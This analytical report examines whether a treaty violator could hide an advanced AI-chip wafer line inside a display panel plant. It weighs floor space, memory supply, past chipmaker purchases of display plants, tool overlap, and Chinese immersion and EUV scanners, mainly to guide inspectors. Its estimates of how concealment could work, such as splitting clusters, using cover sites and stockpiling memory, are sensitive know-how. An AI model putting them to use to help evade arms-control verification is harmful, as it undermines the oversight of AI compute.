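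Anyone with so many chips would also have to hide the data centres. Scher and colleagues judge in their notes that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, that it is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 are to find, and that searches may become quite difficult below 100. A violator could split the chips among many sites, though training would be somewhat slower. The output figures therefore show how much computing power the line could supply, but a violator might be able to use only part of it.

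### The memory the line would not make

AI processors spend much of their time moving data, and a logic line does not make the memory they need. The H100 gets its 80 gigabytes from five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of thin memory chips. The smaller line would need more than 1.1 million stacks a year at a yield of 30 per cent, and almost 380,000 even at 10 per cent.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needed for a hidden line's chips would be hard to divert unnoticed from the two or three companies that dominate the market, especially under a treaty that monitored HBM production. A state could stockpile HBM before the treaty took effect, but it would have to buy enough for several years of production. HBM supply therefore limits the size of a hidden line much more tightly than floor space does.

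Making the memory in the same plant would require a second line with a different process. If each stack has eight memory dies of 110 square millimetres, one processor needs 40 of them, and about 580 fit on a wafer. Each logic wafer with 19 good processors would then need 1.3 wafers of memory, before counting faulty dies or the extra chip at the base of each stack. The hidden operation would more than double in size, and its engineers would have to master memory production as well as logic.

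The violator could instead use the graphics memory found on gaming cards, which more companies make and which needs no stacking. It supplies data more slowly, so the processor would sit idle more often, but Scher and colleagues consider memory less important to AI training than the number of operations per second. If a treaty controlled HBM but not graphics memory, a hidden line could still make usable processors, though they would perform worse.

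### Room beside the display line

Whether the line fits depends on the size of the panel plant's cleanroom, which has to be estimated. If t6 has the same proportion of cleanroom as TSMC's two fabs, its 900,000 square metres of floor include 150,000 to 220,000 square metres of cleanroom. t6's proportion may well be higher, because display tools are so large.

| Wafer starts a month | Cleanroom needed (m²) | Share of t6's cleanroom | Equivalent panel output (sheets a month) |
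|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000–6,000 | 2–4% | 1,800–3,600 |
| 10,000 | 20,000–25,000 | 9–17% | 8,000–15,000 |

The last column assumes that panel output falls in proportion to the space lost. On that basis, t6 could house the smaller line and still make more than 86,000 sheets a month. With the larger line, it could still make at least 75,000 sheets a month, which would be a very large display business.

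The fit is tighter than these shares suggest, partly because the array hall, which has the most suitable air, is only part of the cleanroom. If the hall makes up a third of the cleanroom, the smaller line would take up 5 to 12 per cent of the hall and the larger line 27 to 50 per cent. With sealed wafer pods, some tools could stand in the less clean cell hall, but not all of its floor will be suitable.

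The free space also has to be in one piece. Glass passes through a panel line in a fixed order, so an owner cannot remove 3 per cent of the tools from every stage and put a wafer line in the gaps. The owner would have to leave part of a new building empty, close one of several parallel sets of tools or move storage elsewhere. These options are easier in a plant that its owner equips in phases than in one that is full and running at capacity.

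Older plants have less room. The plant TSMC bought from Innolux has about 317,000 square metres of floor. By the same estimate, the larger line would take between a quarter and a half of its cleanroom, and the display business might not survive alongside it. The smaller line would take 5 to 11 per cent.

A line of 1,000 wafer starts a month would therefore probably fit in most large panel plants, and one of 10,000 in the largest. Inspectors could not rule out a site just because its display line was still busy, since a few thousand square metres would be enough to make tens of thousands of H100-equivalents a year. A violator would be more likely to run short of scanners, memory or skilled engineers than of floor space.

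## What chipmakers have done with display plants they bought

The engineering figures suggest that some panel plants could hold a wafer line after a refit, but nobody has published a trial of it. The closest substitute is the record of chip companies openly buying old display plants, which goes back more than a decade. These buyers could study the drawings and inspect the buildings first, and they were spending their own money, so their choices are some evidence of what the shells are good for. Nearly all of them wanted the buildings for packaging or testing. One company put a wafer line for older kinds of chips into a former display plant. A search of the trade press and company filings found no display building that became a fab for advanced logic.

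### TSMC's plant in Tainan

In August 2024 TSMC agreed to buy a Gen 5.5 plant in Tainan from the Taiwanese panel maker Innolux for NT$17.14 billion (about US$530 million). Innolux had shut the plant in 2023 because it could no longer make panels there at a competitive cost. According to Taipei Times, TSMC did not say whether it wanted the building for panel-level packaging, which puts chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, or for CoWoS, its established method of joining AI processors to high-bandwidth memory. TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux's Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024) reported a rumour that TSMC might use the plant for advanced wafer production.

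TSMC turned the plant into a packaging plant, which it calls AP8. *TSMC pays NT$38.8B for AUO's Taichung display plant* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article based on stock-exchange filings, mentions reports from late 2024 that small-scale production was expected about 16 months after the signing. Asia Business Daily reported in February 2026, 18 months after the signing, that the plant was packaging and testing chips.

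DIGITIMES gives the plant's size as 317,445 square metres, while TrendForce gives "96,000 square meters". TrendForce's figure is almost certainly in ping, a Taiwanese unit of floor area. A filing by the packaging company ASE, which Washinmura (2026) carries in machine translation, lists the area of another Innolux plant in both units, and those figures put one ping at 3.306 square metres. At that rate, 317,445 square metres is 96,021 ping, which matches TrendForce's number. Anyone compiling a list of sites from press reports could mistake ping for square metres and understate a plant's floor area by more than two-thirds.

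### The sales of 2024 to 2026

Taiwan's panel makers have since sold many more of their older plants. The table lists display plants that chip companies have bought or leased since 2021. An asterisk marks a use inferred from the buyer's business.

| Date | New occupant | Display plant | Price (NT$ billion) | Floor area (m²) | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2021 | VIS | AUO L3B, Hsinchu | 0.9 | 48,432 | 200 mm wafers, older chips |
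| Aug 2024 | TSMC | Innolux Gen 5.5, Tainan | 17.1 | 317,445 | Packaging |
| Aug 2024 | Micron | AUO colour-filter plants | 8.1 | 146,033 and 32,500 | Wafer testing |
| Nov 2024 | Samsung Electronics | Samsung Display, Cheonan | Lease | 280,000 (site) | Memory packaging |
| Nov 2025 | Powertech | AUO L3C, Hsinchu | 6.9 | – | Panel-level packaging |
| Mar 2026 | ChipMOS | Innolux module plant, Tainan | 0.9 | – | Testing and packaging |
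| Early 2026 | SPIL | Innolux Plant 2, Tainan | 6.3 | 139,168 | Packaging* |
| Apr 2026 | ASE | Innolux Plant 5, Tainan | 14.9 | 184,314 | AI chip packaging |
| Apr 2026 | SPIL | Plant in Tainan, seller unclear | 4.3 | 92,800 | Packaging* |
| Jul 2026 | ASE | AUO C5E, Kaohsiung | 6.3 | – | Packaging* |
| Oct 2026 | TSMC | AUO L5C and L7, Taichung | 38.8 | 429,030 | Not disclosed |
| Nov 2026 | SPIL | AUO Huaya, Taoyuan | 19.7 | – | Packaging* |

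ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, Powertech and ChipMOS all package and test chips that other companies make. Kuo and Li reported the sale to Powertech in *AUO's Hsinchu exit comes ahead of a major OLED supply shift*. Kuo and Chen describe the purchase as mainly a way to expand panel-level packaging. ChipMOS wanted more capacity for memory and logic chips used in AI devices, according to Taipei Times (2026). The plant ChipMOS bought had only assembled modules, so it is a poor guide to what an array hall can hold.

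Kuo and Chen reported in February 2026 that Innolux's Plants 5 and 2 were still full of equipment. The company planned to clear Plant 5 by June and Plant 2 by September. The memory maker Micron was rumoured to be buying Plant 5, but Kuo reported in *ASE Holdings to acquire Innolux Fab 5 for US$460 million* that ASE bought it in April. According to Taiwan News, ASE will use the plant to package AI and high-performance chips, and agreed to pay a further NT$982 million, nearly 7 per cent of the price, to help Innolux move its machines out sooner. Plant 2, a Gen 4 line for medical and other small panels, went to SPIL, according to DIGITIMES.

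AUO, Innolux's main Taiwanese rival, had more trouble selling its Huaya plant in Taoyuan. In July 2026 it agreed to sell the plant for NT$19.7 billion to Quanta, which planned to be making AI servers there by the second half of 2027 (Kuo, 2026, *Quanta buys AUO Taoyuan factory for NT$19.7B to expand AI server capacity*). Sean reports that the companies cancelled the deal in October because they could not agree on the plant's specifications and handover dates. DIGITIMES reported on 27 November that SPIL would buy the plant at the same price (*友達華亞廠閃電換手新買家 197億元賣給矽品、處分利益104億元*, 2026). AUO also sold its Kaohsiung plant to ASE in July (Kuo, 2026, *AUO sells two plants in two days*).

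It is unclear who sold the other Tainan plant. The machine-translated filing, Washinmura's *AU Optronics Announces Disposal of Nanke Factory Building and Associated Facilities* (2026), names AUO in its title. But TrendForce's *AUO Sells Singapore Plant to Western Digital for NT$8.75B* puts AUO's plant sales for 2026, up to early September, at NT$34.7 billion. The Huaya, Kaohsiung and Singapore plants account for all of that, which leaves out the NT$4.32 billion Tainan sale, so the filing's title is probably wrong.

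Kuo and Chen reported a rumour that LG Display would sell P7, a former LCD plant in Paju, South Korea, to the memory maker SK Hynix. This much-discussed sale may never have been under negotiation. An SK Hynix representative told Kuo and Chen that the company had not moved forward with any such talks, and LG Display was renting the plant to its own subsidiaries.

### Earlier cases and other countries

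TSMC's first well-known conversion came ten years before the Tainan deal. In 2014 it paid about US$85 million for a plant in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, where the American chip designer Qualcomm had planned to make low-power screens called Mirasol. TSMC turned the plant into a packaging site, and by 2016 it was packaging iPhone processors there.

The Japanese company Rapidus, which was founded to make 2-nanometre chips, took space for a packaging development line in Seiko Epson's plant in Chitose, Hokkaido, where Epson makes small panels for projectors. This case is closer than most to the layout a cover site would need, because chip work moved into part of a display maker's premises. But Rapidus put only packaging there and built a new fab nearby for its wafers.

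Samsung Electronics is converting an underused LCD plant in Cheonan, South Korea, owned by its affiliate Samsung Display. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Build State-of-the-Art Semiconductor Facility in Cheonan* describes a lease under which Samsung would install packaging equipment for high-bandwidth memory between December 2024 and December 2027. Herald Business reported in 2026 that Samsung's chairman had toured working memory-packaging lines on the former LCD site.

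Micron's purchase also supports memory production. TheLostSwede, news editor of the hardware site TechPowerUp, reported that Micron would test wafers in the AUO plants for its memory fabs elsewhere in Taiwan. AUO was to lease back one plant and continue making colour filters there. Display production can therefore continue on a chipmaker's property, although a separate building is much easier to arrange than a shared hall. TheLostSwede places all the plants in Taichung, but Taipei Times (2024) was covering AUO's own filing and is probably right to place the closed colour-filter factory in Tainan.

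Some companies bought or leased display plants for purposes other than making chips. The panel maker HannStar leased idle plants in Tainan to the server maker Wiwynn, according to Kuo and Chen. Sharp sold parts of its Gen 10 plant in Sakai to the Japanese telecoms companies SoftBank and KDDI, which wanted the space and power supply for AI data centres.

### The search for a front-end fab

AUO's L3B in Hsinchu is the only display plant known to have become a working wafer fab. Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, announced in April 2021 that it would buy the plant for NT$905 million. SemiMedia's *VIS acquires AUO's fab to expand production capacity of 200mm* (2021) gives an area of 48,432 square metres and a planned capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month. The wafers are 200 mm across and have less than half the area of 300 mm wafers. VIS makes display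 drivers and power-management chips, not processors.

VIS took over the plant on 1 January 2022. According to Taipei Times (2022), the company did not expect any output until the first half of 2023, 20 to 26 months after the announcement and 12 to 18 months after the handover. The same article reports that VIS budgeted NT$24 billion for investment in 2022, most of it to equip the plant for 20,000 wafers a month, half its planned capacity. That share comes to more than NT$12 billion, at least 13 times the price of the building.

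The building's history is somewhat uncertain. Chen and Shen, in *VIS to buy AUO fab for NT$905 million*, describe it as an LCD panel maker's plant, but the news agency CNA described it as an 8-inch (200 mm) semiconductor fab that AUO had acquired in 1999. CNA may have been referring to its future use. But if the building was originally designed for chips, it would prove little about display shells.

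If L3B was an ordinary display plant, it is still useful evidence about floors. The kind of chips VIS makes usually have features of about 0.1 to 0.5 micrometres, and making them requires a floor that meets roughly VC-D, a stricter vibration limit than an LCD plant normally needs. VIS must therefore have found or created such a floor under its scanners. But L3B is a small, old plant, and its floor is no guide to the long truss floors of some other display plants.

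In two other cases, chipmakers reused the site but not, as far as is known, the building. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, reported that TSMC once bought a plant from HannStar, then demolished and rebuilt it because panel plants and fabs have different layouts. This was probably the LCD plant in Tainan whose purchase DIGITIMES reported in 2020. The account is second-hand and only a sentence long, but no other source gives a chipmaker's reason for not reusing a display plant's building.

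Mitsubishi Electric had a similar choice in Japan. It considered turning its LCD plant in Kumamoto Prefecture into a factory for power chips, which control large currents in cars and machinery, according to DIGITIMES. The factory it opened in October 2025 is at Shisui, its former LCD site, but *Mitsubishi Electric opens SiC plant amid cooling EV market* (Chiang) describes a new building that cost about 100 billion yen. It is unclear what happened to the old one.

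Loose wording in the press makes this search harder. The Korea Times (2024) wrote that Samsung would turn its Cheonan plant into a "semiconductor fabrication plant", but the equipment it listed was for packaging. TheLostSwede called Micron's planned work front-end wafer testing, although testing a finished wafer adds no circuits to it. An inspectorate that sorted plants by these labels would wrongly record several front-end conversions.

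### The count by new use

The count below covers the sales in the first table plus the earlier and foreign cases. It also includes an old Gen 3.5 plant that Innolux converted to panel-level packaging for its own use, and AUO's Singapore plant, which went to the hard-drive maker Western Digital. It leaves out the cancelled Quanta sale and the P7 rumour.

| New use | Cases | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, with or without testing | 12 | TSMC (2), SPIL (3), ASE (2), Samsung, Powertech, ChipMOS, Rapidus, Innolux |
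| Testing for memory production | 1 | Micron |
| Servers or data centres | 2 | Wiwynn, Sharp's Sakai site |
| Data-storage company, use not stated | 1 | Western Digital |
| Front-end production of older chips in the display building | 1 | VIS |
| New building on the site | 2 | TSMC at HannStar's plant, Mitsubishi Electric |
| Not disclosed | 1 | TSMC in Taichung |
| Front-end production of advanced logic | 0 | – |

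The zero should be interpreted cautiously. Most of these plants are in Taiwan and none is in mainland China, which has most of the world's large working panel plants. Many were also small or old. Kuo (2026) notes in *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs* that Taiwanese companies are mainly phasing out lines of Gen 5.5 and below. A list of openly reported purchases would also not include a secret conversion.

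### Unfit shells, or a shortage of packaging?

The pattern may exist because display shells are unsuitable for advanced front-end work, or simply because buyers needed packaging space most.

Packaging was certainly in short supply. When TSMC bought the Tainan plant, it was trying to more than double its CoWoS capacity in both 2024 and 2025. According to the newspaper Liberty Times, Jun He, TSMC's vice-president for advanced packaging, said in September 2026 that demand was growing by 80 per cent a year and that he expected it to stay strong until 2029. By Sean's calculation, the price TSMC paid per square metre rose from about NT$54,000 in Tainan, which was below both independent appraisals, to about NT$90,400 in Taichung two years later, where it accepted the higher appraisal. An industry consultant quoted in 東森美洲電視's *CoPoS產能狂擴張！傳台積電要買友達中科兩廠* (2026) thought that TSMC was buying finished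 plants because land in Taiwan is scarce and construction is slow.

The buyers' identities weaken the evidence further. Eight of the twelve packaging cases involve companies that do not make advanced chips. ASE, for example, would have used its buildings for packaging however good the floors were. Only five decisions to package or test came from companies that make, or plan to make, advanced logic or memory wafers: two by TSMC and one each by Samsung, Rapidus and Micron. If the shells were perfectly suitable and each decision had a one-in-five chance of favoring front-end work, all five would still have gone to packaging or testing about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

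Other evidence suggests a problem with the buildings. TSMC needs more front-end capacity as well as more packaging, and it puts advanced processes into old chip fabs. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) cites a report that TSMC plans to upgrade the older half of its Fab 15 in Taichung from 28-nanometre-class chips to 4-nanometre ones. The same article reports that TSMC wanted AUO's plants next door for packaging. In Chitose, Rapidus also put packaging in a display plant and front-end production in a chip fab. TSMC knocked down the display plant it acquired from HannStar.

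Cost may explain these choices better than physical unfitness does. Even at VIS, which uses relatively cheap tools for older chips, the equipment cost many times more than the building. Tools for an advanced fab cost billions of dollars, so even a slight loss of yield caused by the floor could soon cancel out any saving on the building. TSMC also prefers to copy its newest fabs closely, as it is doing in Arizona, and a display hall with the wrong column spacing would force it to redesign the layout. Packaging tools are cheaper and most packaging work is far coarser, so a ready-made building is worth more to a packager and its flaws matter less.

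Unlike a chipmaker, a violator would want the building for cover, so it could accept a lower yield, an awkward layout and a costly repair to the floor under a few scanners. The purchases therefore show that display plants are a second choice for advanced wafer production, not that they cannot house it. However, none of them is a working example of such production that a violator could follow, and the one front-end conversion was for much less demanding chips.

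TSMC's newest purchase could provide better evidence. 东方财富网's *台积电以约12亿美元收购友达光电台中工厂及相关设施* (2026) summarises the filing, in which TSMC said only that the nine buildings in Taichung were for operations and production. They house a Gen 5 line and a Gen 7.5 line, the second of which handles larger glass than the Gen 5.5 plant in Tainan did. The buildings are next to a fab that already makes 7-nanometre chips.

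AUO is still making panels at the two Taichung plants. According to EconoTimes' *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (2026), AUO must move the work elsewhere and customers must approve the replacement lines before production can stop, which its workers expect to happen in April 2027 at L5C and September 2027 at L7. If the conversion then takes 16 months, as expected for the already empty plant in Tainan, TSMC could start production between August 2028 and January 2029. That would suit its panel-level packaging, which TrendForce thinks is likely to reach mass production in late 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If TSMC installed wafer scanners instead, Taichung would be the first known case of advanced front-end production in a display building.

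## Whether display tools and staff could make logic chips

A wafer line in a panel plant would need new machines and people who could run them. The plant would already have machines and engineers for deposition, etching and cleaning, which share names with steps in chipmaking, but their usefulness for making chips would vary by step.

### The tools, type by type

Panel scanners print features tens of times too wide for advanced logic and align layers too loosely, so a wafer production line would need its own lithography machines. Nikon and Canon sell scanners for both panels and wafers, but of the two, only Nikon sells immersion machines for wafers. ASML makes no panel scanners. Panel and wafer lines also use different machines to apply resist. A panel machine spreads it through a slit as long as the sheet is wide, while a wafer machine drips it onto the spinning wafer. Tokyo Electron, a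 Japanese toolmaker, sells both kinds.

Deposition looks more promising, because both industries use plasma to deposit silicon nitride and silicon oxide films, and Applied Materials sells chambers for both. A panel chamber could probably put a passable nitride film on wafers held on a carrier. But displays can tolerate variations of several per cent in film thickness, while McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, describes wafer tools that build films one atomic layer at a time, where a single missing layer can ruin a production run. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was urging Congress to tighten export controls and had reason to stress the difficulty, but engineers would agree with him on this point.

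Panel makers often want etched edges to slope so that the next film covers the step without cracking. Chipmakers need almost vertical walls, because a slope would take up the space between neighbouring lines. Panel plants also etch many of their metal films with acid, which cuts sideways under the resist about as much as it cuts down. This does little harm to a 3-micrometre line but would remove a 20-nanometre line. Tokyo Electron sells plasma etchers for both glass and wafers.

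Panel lines clean glass on a conveyor with brushes, sprays and jets of air. Brushes would ruin the transistor fins on an advanced wafer. Careless drying would too, because the surface tension of the rinse water can pull neighbouring fins together. Wafer cleaners therefore spin one wafer at a time and control how it dries. SCREEN, another Japanese company, sells equipment to both industries.

Ion implanters are probably the display tools that come closest to being useful for making logic chips. Polysilicon display lines move the glass through a wide, ribbon-shaped beam of ions, and the same beam could dope a wafer well enough for some older chips. It would not give the control over angle and depth that fin-shaped transistors require. Nissin Ion Equipment in Japan makes implanters for both displays and chips. Chip plants also use lasers similar to those that crystallise silicon on glass, but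 a wafer line would still need lamp-heated chambers for its main anneals.

Display makers inspect panels with cameras that detect flaws about a micrometre across and with electrical tests of the finished pixels. According to McGuire, the best wafer tools use electron beams, X-rays and interferometers to measure structures far smaller than a virus. KLA, the American company that leads in wafer inspection, bought the display-inspection company Orbotech in 2019. In 2024 KLA announced that it was leaving the display business, and it now only services machines already installed.

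Robots built to handle display glass cannot pick up wafers, and a new logic line would also need wafer pods, loading ports and overhead vehicles. The Japanese company Daifuku builds transport systems for both display and chip plants. Display staff could quickly learn the software that schedules work and records each item's history, because both kinds of plant use similar systems.

| Tool type | Could the panel version process wafers? | Sells both versions | What staff could carry over |
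|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Not for the chip itself | Nikon, Canon | Handling of resist and masks, basic alignment |
| Deposition | Simple films only, with a carrier | Applied Materials | Plasma, vacuum and gas handling |
| Etching | No | Tokyo Electron | Plasma chemistry, chamber upkeep |
| Cleaning | No | SCREEN | Chemical safety, water purity |
| Implant and anneal | Some implants for older chips | Nissin Ion Equipment | Ion beams and lasers, in polysilicon plants only |
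| Inspection | No | KLA, until it left the display business in 2024 | Sorting and tracing of defects |
| Handling | No | Daifuku | Scheduling software, robot maintenance |

A violator converting a display plant to make logic chips could save almost nothing by keeping its old tools. The overlap in suppliers matters more to an inspectorate. A crate from Nikon or Applied Materials is ordinary at a panel plant, and an inspector could tell which industry the machine inside belongs to only from its model and serial number.

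### What a free building saves

McGuire puts tools at 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, a figure from a 2024 article by the construction writer Brian Potter on how to build a $20 billion fab. For a fab at that price, the tools would cost $14 billion to $16 billion and everything else $4 billion to $6 billion.

A panel plant would supply only part of "everything else", because it would need a refit. If it supplied half, getting the plant for free would save 10 to 15 per cent of the total cost. That saving would matter little to a state that wanted AI chips badly enough to break a treaty. Such a state would choose a panel plant because it would save construction time and provide an innocent explanation for the site.

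The same figure suggests that inspectors should look at equipment suppliers and deliveries. Most of a fab's cost is machines from a small number of companies, and those machines have to be delivered to the plant even if it is presented as a display fab.

### Who could supply the missing tools

Five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for wafer tools, by McGuire's count: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japan could probably equip most of a 7-nanometre-class line from its own industry, because Nikon makes immersion scanners and other Japanese companies make tools for most of the remaining steps.

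China is further behind, but it has advanced more in some types of tool than in others. *Crisis breeds opportunities* (2025), an investor report from the Singaporean bank DBS, names NAURA as a maker of a broad range of tools, AMEC for etching and deposition, and ACM for wafer cleaning. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that Chinese chipmakers are buying more and more domestic tools for etching, deposition and cleaning. (DUV is deep ultraviolet, the light that immersion scanners use.) James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) contrasts this progress with lithography, where Chinese output was stuck at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

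McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nanometres. That estimate seems to reflect the weakest tool, the scanner, because the best one then sold by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, was also at the 90-nanometre level. A line that combined Chinese etchers with a few foreign scanners could do much better.

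Two other gaps would remain, one in measuring and inspecting wafers and the other in photoresist. McGuire credits the United States and its allies with the entire market for measurement and inspection, though small Chinese competitors exist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Resist usually spoils within a year or so, so a violator could not stockpile it for a decade as it might stockpile memory chips. A treaty that tracked sales of immersion resist would therefore give some control even over scanners that had already disappeared.

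### Immersion scanners already in China

The United States and its allies have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and have restricted many other tools since 2022. McGuire divides the American rules into four types: a ban on exporting certain advanced tools to anyone in China, a ban on sending any American tool to an advanced Chinese fab, limits on servicing, and limits on selling components to Chinese toolmakers. The Netherlands and Japan have matched the first type fairly closely and the other three only in part.

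The biggest gap in the export controls concerns immersion scanners. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, explains that the controls ban only the most advanced immersion models throughout China. Named companies can't buy the less advanced models, but most other Chinese buyers can. The AI Futures Project gives the NXT:1980Di as the model still available. These scanners can make 7-nanometre-class chips through multiple patterning.

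China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. CNAS reports that Chinese buyers bought 70 per cent of the immersion systems ASML sold in 2024, which would be about 90 of roughly 130. The 180 are therefore probably mostly immersion machines, because the total including simpler DUV scanners should be far higher.

A hidden line making 1,000 wafers a month needs only one immersion scanner if nothing breaks, and a line making 10,000 needs about six. Those are 0.6 and 3.3 per cent of 180 scanners. An agreement would have to begin with an inventory of practically every scanner, because an error of a few per cent could hide enough of them for a substantial line.

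The need for servicing limits what a violator could do with a missing scanner. CNAS cites an expert who says that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months, and argues that China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep the machines running at all. Both were arguing for a ban on servicing, and both may underestimate what a determined owner could do with spare parts if poor performance were acceptable. Still, a scanner would probably lose accuracy without ASML's maintenance, and multiple patterning needs accuracy above all.

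Congress may soon close the gap in the controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would ban exporting immersion systems to anywhere in China or servicing them there, according to James. 葉 (2026) reported on 5 December in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that the bill's supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill before the holiday recess. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules, and the bill would affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron as well as ASML. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden were among the countries that backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

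Even if the bill passes, it will not remove the scanners China already has. It also serves a different purpose from a treaty with China, and a treaty would need China's help to count the machines.

### Scanners made in China

Foreign suppliers would be a weaker check if China could build immersion scanners itself. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started building them. Two days later Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) carries the Reuters text, which repeats The Information's figures of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. A verifier can ask ASML for a customer list,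 but would have to rely on the Chinese state for Aishengna's.

The *Financial Times* later reported a higher figure, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026): a company called Yuliangsheng was due to produce 12 machines by the end of 2026. Aishengna had absorbed some of Yuliangsheng's staff, and the two reports may describe the same effort or overlapping ones. Chipmakers were trying the machine on simpler chips first, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production. The machines reportedly contain lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

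SMEE, which has been helping Yuliangsheng, is also promoting its own scanners. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that SMEE was showing new machines for wafers and packaging, and that SMEE said the wafer machines were moving into volume production.

The AI Futures Project expects 7-nanometre production on Chinese immersion scanners in the mid-2030s. It based that date on how long ASML and the wider industry took to make the same progress, and it published the forecast a month before the news about Aishengna. However, its milestone is large-scale commercial use, a much higher standard than a hidden line would have to meet. A violator could tolerate, up to a point, a scanner that was too slow and unreliable for a commercial fab. If a Chinese scanner had a third of the output of ASML's, two of them would be enough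 for 1,000 wafers a month.

No amount of patience will make up for poor overlay. In a note that Reuters quoted, JP Morgan analysts listed overlay among the things that separate a handful of machines from tools fit for mass production. Nobody outside the project seems to know how well the Chinese scanners align one layer with the next, and that figure would be a better measure of the threat than the number of machines built.

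### The extreme-ultraviolet prototype

With EUV machines, a violator could make better chips in fewer steps. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor, so it would not fit easily in a corner of a panel plant.

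A separate effort by the start-up Langdao Silex covers only the EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's current machines have sources of around 500 watts, more than 30 times the power of Langdao Silex's 15-watt source. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that specialists interviewed by the Korea Herald doubted that China could build a viable EUV scanner within ten years.

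Bloomberg reported in 2026 that American officials also suspected that one of ASML's own EUV machines had reached China, and Asia Times summarised the dispute. The officials offered no public evidence. ASML replied that none of its 314 working EUV machines or 26 retired ones was in China, that it can detect when a machine loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without its help. If that is right, ASML already has something close to the inventory of EUV scanners that a treaty would need. Immersion scanners are older, more numerous and much easier to lose track of. Reuters found used ASML lithography equipment in Chinese online auctions as recently as October 2025.

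### Packaging on large panels

Display tools are well suited to one kind of chip work, panel-level packaging. Machines place finished dies on a rectangular panel and embed them in resin, or mount them on a sheet of prepared wiring. The contacts on a die are too small and close together to connect to a circuit board, so the packager builds redistribution layers, thin layers of copper wiring that spread the connections out or link one die to its neighbours.

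The packager begins each layer with an insulating polymer and opens small holes in it down to the contacts. A thin film of metal and then a layer of resist are added on top. After the resist is exposed and developed, a plating bath fills the pattern with copper. The packager then strips the resist, etches away the thin metal between the lines and starts on the next layer. The lines are usually about 2 to 10 micrometres wide, or 1 micrometre in the most demanding designs. Panel scanners can print lines that fine, and the panels, like display glass, are large and flat and tend to warp.

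Nikon (2025) announced the DSP-100, a chip-packaging machine that combines the company's chip lithography with the multi-lens system of its panel scanners. It prints 1.0-micrometre lines with an overlay accuracy of ±0.3 micrometres, which matches the overlay accuracy of one of Nikon's Gen 8 panel scanners. It processes 50 panels of 510 × 515 millimetres an hour and accepts panels up to 600 millimetres square. Instead of a photomask, it uses an electronic light modulator, which can adjust the pattern when a panel has warped.

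Square panels waste less space than round wafers. A 600-millimetre panel holds 36 packages, each 100 millimetres square, while a 300-millimetre wafer holds four, which explains Nikon's claim of a ninefold gain. Nikon's *Development of a 1.5 µm Resolution Digital Lithography System* (2026) describes a second machine, due in fiscal 2027, that will give up some resolution to process at least 65 panels an hour.

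One DSP-100 could serve a large hidden operation. A 510 × 515 millimetre panel holds 25 packages of that size, so at 50 panels an hour the tool could pattern one layer on 1,250 packages an hour, or six layers on about 208. A line that starts 1,000 wafers a month with a 30 per cent yield makes 227,000 good dies a year, or about 26 an hour. If each package held one processor, the DSP-100 could pattern the packages for eight such lines.

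Display makers are moving into panel-level packaging. Innolux converted a Gen 3.5 display line in Tainan, which had used sheets of about 620 × 750 millimetres. Packaging panels are close to that size, so an owner can keep some of the coating, exposure and wet-process tools, which is impossible in a conversion to advanced wafers. Innolux has not published a full list of what it kept. *From LCD powerhouse to AI enabler* (Kuo, 2026) places advanced packaging among the fields where Taiwan's panel makers hope to use their skill in precision manufacturing. Demand appears solid. *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* (Han, 2026) reported that customers had already reserved most of the panel-level capacity that Powertech plans to bring into mass production by mid-2027.

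The Chinese company HKC, the world's third-largest supplier of LCD panels, is taking a more conventional route. *HKC invests US$590M in advanced chip packaging to escape the LCD cycle* (Li, 2026) reports that the company plans to invest 4 billion yuan (about US$590 million) in chip packaging and testing. But the project is for 12-inch wafers, so it is weak evidence that HKC can reuse its panel tools.

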